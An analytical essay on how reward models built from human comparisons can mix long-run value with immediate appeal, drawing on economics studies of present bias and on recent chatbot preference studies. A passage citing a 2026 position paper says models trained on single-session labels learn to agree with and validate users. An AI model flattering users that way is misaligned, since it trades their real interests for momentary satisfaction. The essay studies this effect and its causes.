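Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, describe this kind of choice with a single weight. In their model, every film has two values for a given viewer: what she really gets out of watching it, and how strongly it attracts her when she is choosing. Call these *long-run value* (u) and *immediate appeal* (v). She picks the film with the highest score:

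Score = λu + (1 − λ)v

The *choice weight* λ (lambda) ranges from 0, where she chooses entirely by immediate appeal, to 1, where she chooses entirely by long-run value.

Anwar and colleagues leave open what u and v consist of, but the β–δ model suggests one answer. With δ set to 1, splitting x₀ into βx₀ and (1 − β)x₀ gives this value for an option chosen on the spot:

x₀ + β(x₁ + x₂ + …) = β(x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + …) + (1 − β)x₀

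If u is the total value over all periods and v is the value in the first period, this is the same score with λ equal to β. In an advance choice, β cancels out, so the first period gets no extra weight and λ is 1.

In Read and van Leeuwen's imaginary pair, the should option is again worth 112.5 + 12.5 = 125 and the want option is worth 100 + 50 = 150.

If a should option has the lower total, it trails on both u and v, and no value of λ makes it win.

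The weight can also describe choices that present bias doesn't explain. If an hour's thought makes people more patient, as it did for the people counting zeros, λ rises even though the timing of the rewards hasn't changed. Anwar and colleagues give each person two weights, one for choosing a film and another for rating it afterwards. They assume that the weight for rating is higher, because people reflect more when they rate, which is plausible but not a finding.

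### Hints or the full solution

Suppose answer A to a homework question gives hints and answer B gives the full solution. In Bradley–Terry scores, A leads by 2 on long-run value and trails by 3 on immediate appeal. With weight λ on long-run value and 1 − λ on immediate appeal, A's overall lead over B is 2λ − 3(1 − λ), or 5λ − 3.

| Choice weight (λ) | A's score minus B's | Share of people preferring A |
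|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | −1 | 27% |

The ranking flips at 0.6, even though people still value each answer the same. This is the same threshold as G/L in the β–δ model. B offers 3 more units immediately and A is 2 ahead in total, so A must offer 5 more later, which makes G/L 3/5.

The numbers are invented, but there is some evidence that hints are worth more in the long run. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who had used an AI system gave up more readily when they later had to work without it. This was mainly true of those who had used the AI to get direct solutions. Another 82 participants, 27% of those with access to the AI, said they had used it for hints or clarification. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for solutions may have been less persistent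 to begin with.

Some students also have good reasons to want the solution. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (2025) studies an AI teaching assistant with a "See Solution" button. Some students thought they pressed it because they lacked self-control, but others said it helped them learn. Procrastinators didn't seem to use it more than anyone else. For a student who learns best from worked solutions, B may be both more valuable in the long run and more appealing.

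Present bias of the usual size would not reverse the majority preference in this pair. With a β of 0.7, at the low end of the estimates for food and work, λ is 0.7 in the moment and 62% of people still prefer the hints. For λ to fall to 0.4, there would have to be a stronger temptation, such as a deadline in an hour, or one of the other causes of reversal would have to contribute.

The shifts of 10 to 30 points that seem reasonable to expect from the snack experiments are also smaller than the 46-point gap between 73% and 27%. If moving from a distant judgement to an immediate one lowers the should option's share by 20 points, the ranking changes only when 50% to 70% of the distant judges preferred that option. For other pairs, distance changes the size of the gap in scores but not which option scores higher.

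### When developers pool the comparisons

Suppose a developer has comparisons of A and B from annotators, whose λ is 0.8, and from users, whose λ is 0.4. She trains one reward model on all of them. The model is given the prompt and the answers, but not who compared them or when.

If each group supplies half of the comparisons, A wins 50% of them and the learned difference in score is zero, although each group has a clear preference. If there are three annotator comparisons for every user comparison, A wins about 62% and the learned difference is 0.47 in A's favour. If the ratio is reversed, the difference is 0.47 in B's favour.

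Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the mixture more precise. The ranking depends on the ratio of annotators to users, which a developer might well choose based on cost.

The learned difference for the 3-to-1 mix is 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 weighted average of the two groups' score differences, because pooling averages the shares of people who choose each option, not the scores behind their choices. The gap is small here but becomes large when one group is nearly unanimous. If annotators favoured A by 4 points of score, 98% of them would choose it. Mixing their comparisons equally with those of the same users would produce a learned difference of only 0.51, although the average of the two score differences is 1.5. Doubling the annotators' score difference to 8 would raise the learned difference only to 0.55, because nearly all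 of them already choose A.

Small differences in the reward model can become large ones in the system trained on it. In theory, training with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by exp(d/τ), where d is A's learned reward minus B's and τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ at 0.1, a difference of 0.47 multiplies the odds by about 110, a difference of zero leaves them unchanged, and a difference of −0.47 divides them by about 110. In practice, training stops well short of this theoretical effect. Still, a change in the mix of comparisons could turn a chatbot that usually gives hints into one that usually gives solutions.

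Information in the prompts may reduce the problem. If users' comparisons often involve prompts that mention a deadline, the reward model can learn to score solutions higher for those prompts and hints higher for the rest. This works only when the prompt reveals the user's situation, and a student with an hour left may paste in the question without mentioning the deadline.

In real datasets, changing which annotators are included can change the majority judgment. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority's view of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They removed annotators for inconsistency, not distance, so we can't use this figure to estimate how many rankings distance would flip.

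### Three kinds of distance

*Elicitation distance* is how far the person giving a judgement is, in time or involvement, from consuming what she judges. It can take three forms:

- **Later consumption.** She will use what she picks, but not yet, like the office workers who ordered fruit for the following week.
- **No consumption.** She will never use either option.
- **Judging for someone else.** Another person will use what she picks, perhaps immediately.

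The food and film studies tested only later consumption. The other two forms matter more for annotators, who mostly compare answers to strangers' prompts.

The β–δ model doesn't predict which answer someone will choose if she will never use either. Both give her nothing in every period, so the model assigns both a value of zero, whatever her β. She has to choose on some other basis, and might follow the developer's instructions or pick the answer that looks more impressive. She might also imagine being the user, and if she imagines a looming deadline vividly enough, her λ could be close to the student's.

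People with nothing at stake can take later consequences into account, according to an experiment by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They tested two rules for how people compare short clips of behaviour. Under the standard rule, people prefer the clip that earns more reward while it lasts. Under the alternative, which uses regret, they prefer the clip that comes closer to the best possible decisions, so it matters where the clip ends. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't yet hit, and another a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The standard rule favours the first clip because it contains no damage, while the regret rule favours the second.

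Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences between clips from a simple grid game. The regret rule predicted these preferences better, and a reward function learned with it also tended to produce better behaviour.

These rules correspond to the two ends of the λ scale, at least for clips that start from the same position in a game without chance. Reward within the clip represents immediate appeal, and adding the value of the final position gives long-run value. The standard rule therefore has a λ of 0 and the regret rule a λ of 1. People who only watched came closer to 1, but the researchers had taught them the game first, and there is little temptation in a grid game. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge clips by outcomes or by the quality of decisions, and that training or interface design can influence which they do.

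The annotator's role determines whether a difference between annotators and users is an error. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles: annotators can extend the developers' own judgement, provide independent evidence about some fact, or represent the public with authority to decide.

If an annotator represents developers who want the chatbot to teach, she is right to prefer the hints even if every student would take the solution. The same preference is a mistake if her judgement is supposed to be evidence of what students choose in the moment. If she represents the public, someone has to decide whether the public's advance choices or its immediate ones have authority. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. For instance, a developer could treat annotators' judgements of clarity as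 evidence, and their judgements of how much help to give as an extension of the developer's own policy.

### Choosing for someone else

Research on choices for other people doesn't agree on whether they favour should options or want options.

*Goal Management in Sequential Choices* (Laran, 2010) found that people choose more indulgently for family and friends than for themselves. In one of the six experiments, according to the press summary *Apples for me, Doritos for you* (2010), participants made four choices in a row from 16 foods, some healthy, such as raisins and celery sticks, and others indulgent, such as doughnuts and ice cream. Half chose for themselves and half for a friend. Laran's explanation is that people balance treats with healthy food when they choose for themselves, but think only about pleasure when they choose for others.

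If annotators behave like this, judging for someone else lowers λ, and they may prefer the full solution even more than the student does.

Studies of money have found the opposite. In *What Is for Me Is Not for You*, Albrecht, Volz and colleagues (2011) scanned people's brains while they chose between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. People chose more patiently for someone else than for themselves. When they chose for themselves, brain areas associated with reward were more active if one of the sums was available immediately. This difference did not appear when they chose for someone else.

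However, greater patience does not necessarily mean less present bias. Someone can be more patient on another person's behalf at every delay and still shift towards the sooner reward when it becomes immediate. Kölle and Wenner, economists who later studied the same question, note that the 2011 experiment found no overall difference in present bias between choices for oneself and for another person.

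The difference in brain activity is also less clear-cut than it first appeared. In a follow-up study, *What Do I Want and When Do I Want It* (Albrecht, Volz and colleagues, 2013), 30 people watched someone else make the choices. Some brain areas again responded to immediate rewards only when the watcher would receive them, but others responded regardless of who would receive the money.

Kölle and Wenner (2021), in *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?*, measured present bias in choices for others more directly. They brought 240 people into a laboratory in Cologne once a week for three weeks. The task was to turn eight-letter strings into numbers with a code table, which took a little over half a minute per string. In the first week, participants divided a workload between the second and third weeks, once for themselves and once for another participant. In the second week, they repeated these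 decisions, with some of the work now due immediately. The researchers then picked one decision at random to carry out.

When deciding for themselves, participants gave 4.9% more work to the earlier date when they chose in advance than when they chose on the day itself. The difference was only 1.2% when they decided for someone else. The estimates of β were about 0.91 for oneself and 0.97 for another person, and the second was not statistically distinguishable from 1.

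On this evidence, choosing for someone else is almost the same as choosing in advance. But the effect on most comparisons would be small. In the homework example, 82% of people prefer the hints at a λ of 0.91, and 86% at a λ of 0.97. The ranking would flip only for pairs with a threshold between those two values. The difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for someone else also disappeared when participants divided work between themselves and another person. People who were present-biased in one kind of decision weren't noticeably more likely to be present-biased in the other.

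Several differences between the experiments could explain why their results differ. Laran's participants chose treats for people they knew, and celery sticks are a poor gift. Albrecht and colleagues had people choose for a stranger, who got more money if the chooser was patient. An annotator also judges for a stranger, so her situation is closer to the second experiment, but if her instructions tell her to pick the more helpful answer, she may see her task as pleasing someone.

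People who choose for others can also have different aims. *(Im)patience by Proxy*, which reports another laboratory experiment, gives the example of a manager who schedules an employee's tasks. She might try to match the schedule he would choose, or to correct for his present bias by choosing more patiently. If she misunderstands his preferences, she may choose poorly either way. Similarly, an annotator who thinks a student wants the answer and one who thinks the student should work it out are both judging on the student's behalf, but they mark different responses as better.

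### What people prefer in answers from AI systems

Some researchers believe that existing comparisons already favour want options. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that labels collected in a single session put too much weight on immediate satisfaction. On this account, models learn to agree with users and validate their views because such answers feel supportive at the time. That would mean a low λ in the training data, whereas the experiments with fruit and films would suggest a high one for distant judges. Both could be right if users judge their own conversations in the moment and annotators judge by first impressions. The argument doesn't rest on comparing near and distant judges, so it can't settle the matter.

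The closest direct test is *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), which studies people who turn to chatbots as authorities on personal questions, such as whether to leave a job. An answer is *oracular* if it gives the person a judgement, a decision or a script. When someone asks whether to do a PhD, telling her to do it is oracular, while giving her facts about programmes or helping her think it through is not. The oracular answer is like the full solution to a homework problem, and the other kinds of answer are like the hints.

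Cheng and colleagues retrained four small open-weight models to give less oracular answers. They recruited 200 people online and kept 198 after a check for bots. Each person saw ten prompts, each with one answer from the original model and one from the retrained version. In every pair, an AI judge had rated the retrained model's answer as less oracular.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of two instructions. Participants told to choose the answer they would prefer picked the retrained model's answer 46% of the time (p = 0.006). Those told to choose as if they wanted to think the situation through and interpret it for themselves picked it 53% of the time (p = 0.048).

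The change of wording therefore reversed the majority. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the first group's choices would score the retrained answers 0.16 lower on average, and one fitted to the second group's would score them 0.12 higher. Both results are close to an even split, and the p-values seem to treat all 1,980 judgements as independent, although each person made ten. The 7-point difference between the groups is more reliable. If the groups were about equal in size, it is roughly three standard errors, or somewhat less after allowing for repeated judgements by the same people.

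Cheng and colleagues changed the stated goal, not the delay, though they present the comparison as a contrast between short-term and long-term preferences. Both groups judged other people's prompts, and neither was about to use an answer. The second group's instruction nearly describes the less oracular answer, so it is surprising that the share rose only to 53%.

People in the first group were as distant from the answers as any annotator, and they still leaned slightly towards being told what to think, so distance alone evidently doesn't guarantee a preference for should options. Answer quality may be part of the reason, since the models whose answers became least oracular also got the lowest scores from an existing reward model. Cheng and colleagues think such scores are lower for clarifying questions because these are less immediately helpful. If so, that reward model has already learned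 to favour the want option.

The same researchers also found a gap between what people say they want from a chatbot and what they ask it for. They analysed about 141,000 messages from 52 people who shared their chat histories. In personal questions, people most often asked the AI to make or approve a decision. But when asked how they would like an AI to respond to such questions, only 6 of the 52 leaned towards being told what to do, while 22 leaned towards being helped to reach their own conclusion and 24 wanted an equal balance. One participant reported tending to hand over decisions when stressed and preferring to work things out when life is calmer.

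This apparent conflict between should and want may have other explanations. Participants answered after seeing a report on their own habits, which many found surprising and some found uncomfortable. They were also describing a general preference, and someone can sincerely want more help with thinking overall and still have a good reason to ask for a decision today.

Students who set themselves rules for using AI report similar lapses. In *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (2026), programming students wrote guidelines for their own use of AI during a course. Of 185 students, 21 said they had valued their guidelines but abandoned them under pressure, such as after starting an assignment too late. Another 23 said they forgot them between checkpoints. The students chose their rules in advance and lapsed in the moment, but nobody recorded what each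 student would have chosen in advance for the specific assignment on which she gave in.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the delay by having people choose between the same two AI answers to use later and to use now. Gebreegziabher and colleagues compared people's ratings of an answer before and after they acted on it, but by then they had also learned more about it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tracks how people's choices about who should receive a kidney change over several days, but the cases were hypothetical, so the patients were no closer to treatment on the last day than on the first.

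*You Know What You Will Like* (2026) does include long waits. It compares how members of a film site predicted they would rate films with the ratings they later gave. When at least 30 days had passed, the predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.55 for a standard recommendation algorithm. After six months the figures were 0.59 and 0.37. People therefore seem to predict what they will enjoy fairly well, which counts against misjudged tastes as the main cause of reversals with films. But the study does not compare advance choices with immediate ones, and someone who correctly predicts that she will give a documentary four stars can still choose the action film when she sits down to watch.

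## Estimating long-run value and immediate appeal separately

When a developer pools annotators' and users' comparisons of two homework answers, the ranking depends on how many comparisons came from each group. If she records who made each comparison, she can measure the gap between the two answers' scores separately for each group. She may then be able to work out how much of each gap comes from long-run value and how much from immediate appeal.

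### Two gaps and two unknowns

Write Δu for answer A's lead over answer B on long-run value, and Δv for its lead on immediate appeal. If annotators have a choice weight of λ₁ and users have a choice weight of λ₂, the two groups' gaps are:

Annotators: D₁ = λ₁Δu + (1 − λ₁)Δv

Users: D₂ = λ₂Δu + (1 − λ₂)Δv

A developer who knows both weights can solve these equations for each pair of answers:

Δu = [(1 − λ₂)D₁ − (1 − λ₁)D₂] / (λ₁ − λ₂)

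Δv = [λ₁D₂ − λ₂D₁] / (λ₁ − λ₂)

In the hints example, 73% of annotators and 27% of users prefer the hints, so the gaps are 1 and −1. With weights of 0.8 and 0.4, the formulas recover the example's original values, with the hints 2 ahead on long-run value and 3 behind on immediate appeal.

If the weights are equal, the formulas divide by zero, because both groups' choices measure the same thing. If the weights are close, the estimates are noisy. With 100 comparisons from each group and weights of 0.8 and 0.4, the standard error of Δv is about 0.5. With weights of 0.97 and 0.91, which match Kölle and Wenner's estimates of β for other people's work and one's own, the standard error is about 6, twice Δv itself. The estimate of Δu would still be usable, with a standard error below 0.5, because both groups would be choosing mainly by long-run value.

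The formulas also assume that both groups choose equally consistently. If users click carelessly and their measured gap shrinks from −1 to −0.5, the developer will conclude that the hints trail by 2 on immediate appeal instead of 3.

Nobody has measured the weights for chatbot answers, and comparing more pairs doesn't reveal them, since each new pair brings two new measurements but also two new unknowns. All the rows in this table fit the homework data perfectly:

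| Annotators' weight | Users' weight | Hints' lead on long-run value | Hints' lead on immediate appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | −3 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −9 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | −2 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | −3 | 2 |

A developer who knows only that annotators give long-run value more weight than users do can rule out the bottom row. A higher gap among annotators then shows that the hints do better on long-run value than on immediate appeal, but not by how much.

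Because the majority reverses in this example, she can also conclude that the hints are the more valuable answer. Without a reversal, even that may be unclear. For example, the gaps might be −0.5 for annotators and −1.5 for users. If annotators gave long-run value a weight of 0.7 and users gave it 0.4, the hints would be 0.5 ahead on long-run value. If the annotators' weight were 0.9 instead, the hints would be 0.3 behind.

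The bottom row is a real possibility, since annotators in a hurry may judge by first impressions. A developer who wrongly assumed that the annotators were the more far-sighted group would then train her chatbot to be appealing while believing she was making it useful.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Watching people in more situations doesn't remove this ambiguity. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a *reward function*, which gives each action's value to her in each situation, and a *planner*, which includes all her biases and turns those values into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both from it.

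Any reward function is provably compatible with any behaviour, because some possible planner would produce that behaviour whatever the rewards are. So even someone who could predict every choice a person would ever make, however far in advance she made it, could not deduce from those choices alone what she values.

The film subscriber may value the documentary and be present-biased on Saturday, or she may value the action film and queue documentaries because it makes her feel cultured. She might also value nothing, or pick films she hates because she is extremely bad at getting what she wants.

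Armstrong and Mindermann show that such absurd explanations can't be rejected in the usual scientific way, by preferring simpler ones. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any program that generates a sensible account of a person's values and biases can also generate her behaviour. A few more lines turn that behaviour into an absurd account, such as one in which her only goal is to do exactly what she does. Absurd accounts are therefore among the simplest. Reversing both the values and the planner in the sensible account, so that she is trying to fail at the opposite goal, also adds almost nothing to the program's length.

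They also conjecture that a sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results depend on the programming language, and they fail in a language contrived to make the sensible account short.

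In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two missing tens, and Bob has been playing confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and have concluded from his manner that he does have them. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. It would help to see what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but an observer could interpret her choice only by already assuming a good deal about how people pursue their goals.

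Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what a person values or what would count as a mistake, and observation alone can't supply them. Standard reward modelling already relies on one: that people pick the better answer except for random error. Another is that annotators give more weight to long-run value. A stronger assumption, which follows from the β–δ model, is that λ is 1 in an advance choice, so the gap in advance choices directly measures the difference in long-run value.

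The theorem allows some of these assumptions to be more plausible than others. It is hard to believe that the subscriber hates every film she watches. But present bias and a wish to feel cultured are both plausible explanations of her choices, and a developer has to decide between them partly on grounds other than the choices themselves.

### A walk past a doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) assumes that people discount later rewards hyperbolically but otherwise plan sensibly, given what they believe. Its main example is a walker on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. She sets off on the shortest route to the café but goes into a doughnut shop she passes just before getting there.

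If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she would have gone to the branch closer to where she started. If she had simply preferred the café, she would have kept walking. We can therefore infer both an advance choice and an immediate one from her route.

Suppose a doughnut gives her 10 units when she arrives and takes away 4 a step later, while the café gives her 4 units when she arrives and an unknown benefit a step later. She divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + d. The nearer doughnut shop is two steps from the start, the other is three, and the café is five. At the start, the café is worth more to her than the nearer doughnut shop only if its later benefit is above about 12. At the door of the second shop, the doughnut is worth more only if that benefit is below about 27. Her walk therefore implies that the café's later benefit is between about 12 and 27, though a different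 rate of discounting would change the range.

Evans and colleagues considered many possible walkers, who differed in how steeply they discounted, what they gained from each restaurant immediately and later, which restaurants they believed were open, whether they foresaw their own changes of mind, and how randomly they acted. They began by treating all values within set limits as equally likely. They then calculated how likely each walker was to take the observed route and used Bayes' rule to update the probabilities.

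In one test, the walker went to the doughnut shop on two trips and to the café on one, when she took a detour to avoid the doughnuts. An algorithm that ignores present bias infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The algorithm that allowed for present bias put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59. The detour was important evidence because a person who expects to give in to temptation has a reason to take a longer route.

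Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 27 of them (54%) thought the walker preferred the café. They present this as agreement with the algorithm, but the result is compatible with an even split. They report a margin of error of 7 points, although a 95% interval for a sample of that size should extend about 14 points each way.

People's explanations also depended on background information. In another experiment, 120 people saw the walker go to the café twice, then rated temptation as the best explanation for her stopping at the doughnut shop. When 31 others saw only the walk that ended there and wrote their own explanations, they more often suggested that she didn't know about the nearer branch or preferred the one she went to.

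This method needs data that show a plan in progress. A single comparison of two answers doesn't show one, but a chat log sometimes might. For example, if a student asks for hints and then demands the full solution two messages later, her messages are rather like the walker's path. But she may have given up on the hints because they were bad, and the algorithm would have to allow for that too.

The inference fails if people abandon plans for reasons it leaves out, such as a taste for variety. Checking it against other people's guesses doesn't fully solve this, because people may share the same mistaken assumptions. Evans and colleagues say the field needs another standard for judging such algorithms, as well as tests in more realistic settings.

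### Long sessions and satisfied users

Operators of online platforms rarely see what a user planned to do, but they see how long she stays. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare these operators to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it. The guests may have loved the crisps, or they may wish someone would take the bowl away.

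In their model, a user has an impulsive system and a reflective one, and looks at a series of items such as videos. Each item gives the reflective system an average benefit of b, until the user has had enough. After each item, there is a chance q that she still wants more. Staying for an item also costs her w, the value of what she could be doing instead. But with probability p, an item makes the impulsive system go straight on to the next one, whether or not she has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*. If she visits the platform, the averages are:

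Net benefit = (b − w)/(1 − q) − pw/(1 − p)

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The second term in each formula covers the time after she has had enough, which lengthens the session and reduces her benefit. With b at 3 and w at 1, changes to the content have these effects:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.67 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
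| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 | 3 |
| Very moreish | 0.50 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |

An operator who sees sessions lengthen from two items to three can't tell whether users are gaining 2 units or losing 1. If he keeps making the content more moreish, sessions lengthen until p reaches 0.8, when they last six items and give users no net benefit. Beyond that point, the user's reflective system expects a loss, so the user stops visiting.

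More moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always worse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that produces the longest sessions isn't the content that benefits users most, it is either more moreish or holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. If none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising session length comes close to maximising benefit.

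The operator needs another measurement to tell these cases apart. He could ask users how many items they wanted to see. If they wanted two and saw five, the three extra items give p/(1 − p) = 3, so p = 0.75. He could also insert breaks and see how many people leave, or check whether sessions are getting longer while fewer people visit.

The survey works only if its answers come from the reflective system. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make the normative assumption that this system's preferences are the person's real ones. Their model also leaves out habits, which could make someone keep visiting a platform that no longer benefits her.

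Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, estimate usefulness from return visits instead of surveys. They assume that a useful session makes a user more likely to return and that this effect lasts, while the effect of a tempting session fades quickly. They prove that, under certain conditions, the timing of visits and a record of what the user saw are enough to separate the two effects if they fade at different rates. But they still have to assume that the longer-lasting effect is usefulness, and that assumption fails for anything people use compulsively for years.

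Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data, where it recovered usefulness well unless the two effects faded at similar rates. One test used 1,024 histories of 1,000 visits each to learn about a single user, far more visits than any real person could make. The proof also requires that what people see doesn't depend on when they visited before, but real recommendation systems adapt to past visits.

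### Ratings after watching

Film services often have both users' choices and their ratings, and Anwar and colleagues use the difference between them. They assume that long-run value counts for more in ratings than in choices, which rules out an interpretation of the data with value and appeal swapped.

Their estimator represents each film's long-run value to a user with a few numbers for the film and a few for the user, and does the same for its immediate appeal. It starts with provisional numbers and weights, then repeats these steps:

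1. Predict each user's ratings, and measure the error.
2. Calculate the choice scores of everything on offer, and add a penalty whenever something the user rejected scores higher than what she chose.
3. Adjust all the numbers and weights to reduce the combined error.

Describing each film with only a few numbers can help pin down the weights from the data, but only if value and appeal each depend on a few traits. In that case, most wrong ways of separating them would require more traits.

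The estimator also has to account for what people do instead when they choose nothing on the platform. One of Anwar's team once rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, and returned it unwatched four months later, but eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. The platform can't see these alternatives, so Anwar and colleagues assume that the alternatives' choice scores follow a normal distribution and estimate its average and spread. They suggest using a short survey to learn the alternatives' average long-run value.

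Their rule is to recommend whatever gives the user the highest expected long-run value, whether or not she accepts the recommendation:

Expected value = P(accepts) × value of the item + P(declines) × average value of the alternative

In this invented example, the user's choice weight is 0.25, and the choice scores of her alternatives average 5, with a standard deviation of 2.

| Recommended video | Long-run value | Immediate appeal | Chance she accepts | Expected value if the alternative is worth 2 | Expected value if the alternative is worth 12 |
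|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 10 | 0 | 11% | 2.8 | 11.8 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 69% | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Cat videos | 3 | 10 | 95% | 2.9 | 3.5 |

The rule recommends the science show if she would otherwise be gambling online, because she would nearly always turn down the lecture. If she would otherwise be revising for an exam, it recommends the lecture, mainly because she will ignore it and go back to work. Anwar and colleagues prove that making the best recommendation in each round is also best over many rounds, as long as the platform knows everything except which alternative the user currently has.

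In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this rule produced more long-run value than recommending by clicks, ratings, value alone or appeal alone, even when the platform had to estimate the values. When the platform's items were more valuable but less tempting than the alternatives, even recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings, because it kept people away from the less valuable alternatives.

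Anwar and colleagues also tested the rule on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. The rule again did better than recommendations based on ratings or clicks, but this is weak evidence that it would help real viewers, because MovieLens doesn't record which films people chose from. The researchers had to construct those lists themselves. They sampled 25 ratings from each selected user and treated each rated film as the user's choice from a list that a ratings-based system might have shown at the time. They counted rated films outside their sample of films as outside alternatives.

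They then set the weight for ratings at 1, so that ratings measured only long-run value, and estimated immediate appeal from the simulated choices. They treated these estimates as the truth and simulated 50 more rounds of viewing. The test shows only that the rule works if viewers behave as their model describes. The dates are also a poor guide to choices, since someone may rate a film years after watching it.

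The assumption about ratings could fail for chatbots too. A user who clicks a thumbs-up as soon as she receives the full solution may be giving immediate appeal as much weight as she did when she asked for it.

### Two judgements of the same chatbot answer

No study of language models appears to have estimated both long-run value and immediate appeal from judgements made in advance and in the moment. Two studies from 2026 collected data that come close to allowing this.

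In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the less oracular answers trailed the originals by 0.16 under the plain instruction and led by 0.12 under the instruction to choose as someone who wants to reason for herself. If the second instruction simply raised the weight on long-run value, the less oracular answers were more valuable and less appealing, but the size of each difference depends on the weights. If long-run value had a weight of 0.4 under the plain instruction and 0.8 under the second, with the rest on appeal, they led by 0.26 on value and trailed by 0.44 on appeal. If the weights were 0.9 and 1, they led by 0.12 on value and trailed by 2.68 on appeal.

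The instruction may also have changed what people judged, rather than how they weighed it. Someone following it assesses whether an answer helps with independent reasoning, even if she sees little long-run value in that.

Cheng and colleagues also tried having the language model infer the user's long-term goals. Before answering, it had to list the three most plausible goals and give each a probability. This didn't make its answers significantly less oracular. The result fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument in one respect, since a request for advice is compatible with many different goals. But the model may have identified the goals correctly and then not used them in its answers.

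Gebreegziabher and colleagues had participants rate the same chats before and after a related event, but they leave open which rating is correct. Changes in the ratings may reflect more than long-run value and immediate appeal, because the user had usually learned something in between. A lower second rating could mean that she now gives immediate appeal less weight, or that she learned something new, such as that the hotel was terrible. Asking some users to rate the chat again after the same delay, but before they have acted on it, would help to separate these explanations. The second ratings may also be a biased sample. The researchers' browser extension asked for one when it detected a related event, and only 71 of the 182 recorded conversations received one, so advice that led to no detectable event is mostly missing.

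For homework, a developer could measure long-run value more directly, by randomly giving students hints or full solutions and testing them a week later. She wouldn't have to do this for every question. To find the difference in long-run value for a pair, she doesn't need both choice weights, but only r, the weight annotators give to immediate appeal divided by the weight users give to it:

Δu = (D₁ − rD₂) / (1 − r)

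In the hints example, r is 0.2/0.6, or one third, and the formula again gives 2. If Δu is proportional to the difference in test results, T, then D₁ equals rD₂ plus a constant times T. The developer could estimate r and that constant from the questions she had tested, then use r for questions where she had only comparisons.

This method would work only if r were about the same for every question, and an approaching deadline might change r. The method would also replace the assumption about whose judgement is more far-sighted with the assumption that a test score a week later measures what the student gains in the long run.

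## Which of the two choices should count

A developer who measured both the long-run value and the immediate appeal of two answers would still have to decide how much each measure should count. Economists face the same decision when they judge whether a policy helps people who choose one thing in advance and another in the moment. An experiment with grocery deliveries shows how much their conclusion depends on how they weigh the two choices.

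Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, offered free deliveries to shoppers at two stores in low-income parts of Chicago and Los Angeles. The 389 shoppers did not know they were in an experiment. Each ordered $10 worth of food from a list of 20 items priced at $1 each. Half the items were fruit and vegetables, and half were sweets and salty snacks. A week later, the person delivering the food surprised each shopper by offering to exchange up to four items for others from the list.

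Before anyone offered them a chance to commit, 46% of the shoppers exchanged at least one item. Some people in Los Angeles ordered twice, so there were 474 orders, and shoppers changed 203 of them. Fewer than half of the changed orders, 96, moved from should options to want options, ending up with a smaller share of fruit and vegetables. Another 16 ended up with a larger share. In the other 91, the balance between produce and snacks stayed the same, as when someone swaps one snack for another. The average basket lost only about 0.2 of an item of produce.

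The exchange also offered a less immediate reward than taking a Snickers in an Amsterdam office, since shoppers in Los Angeles said they ate most of the food within three days rather than immediately.

### Who accepts commitment

The researchers later let shoppers give up the chance to exchange items at a coming delivery. Of the 389 shoppers, 53% accepted this commitment at least once. The rate was 60% among those who had kept their earlier orders, compared with 44% among those who had changed them, and the gap appeared in both cities.

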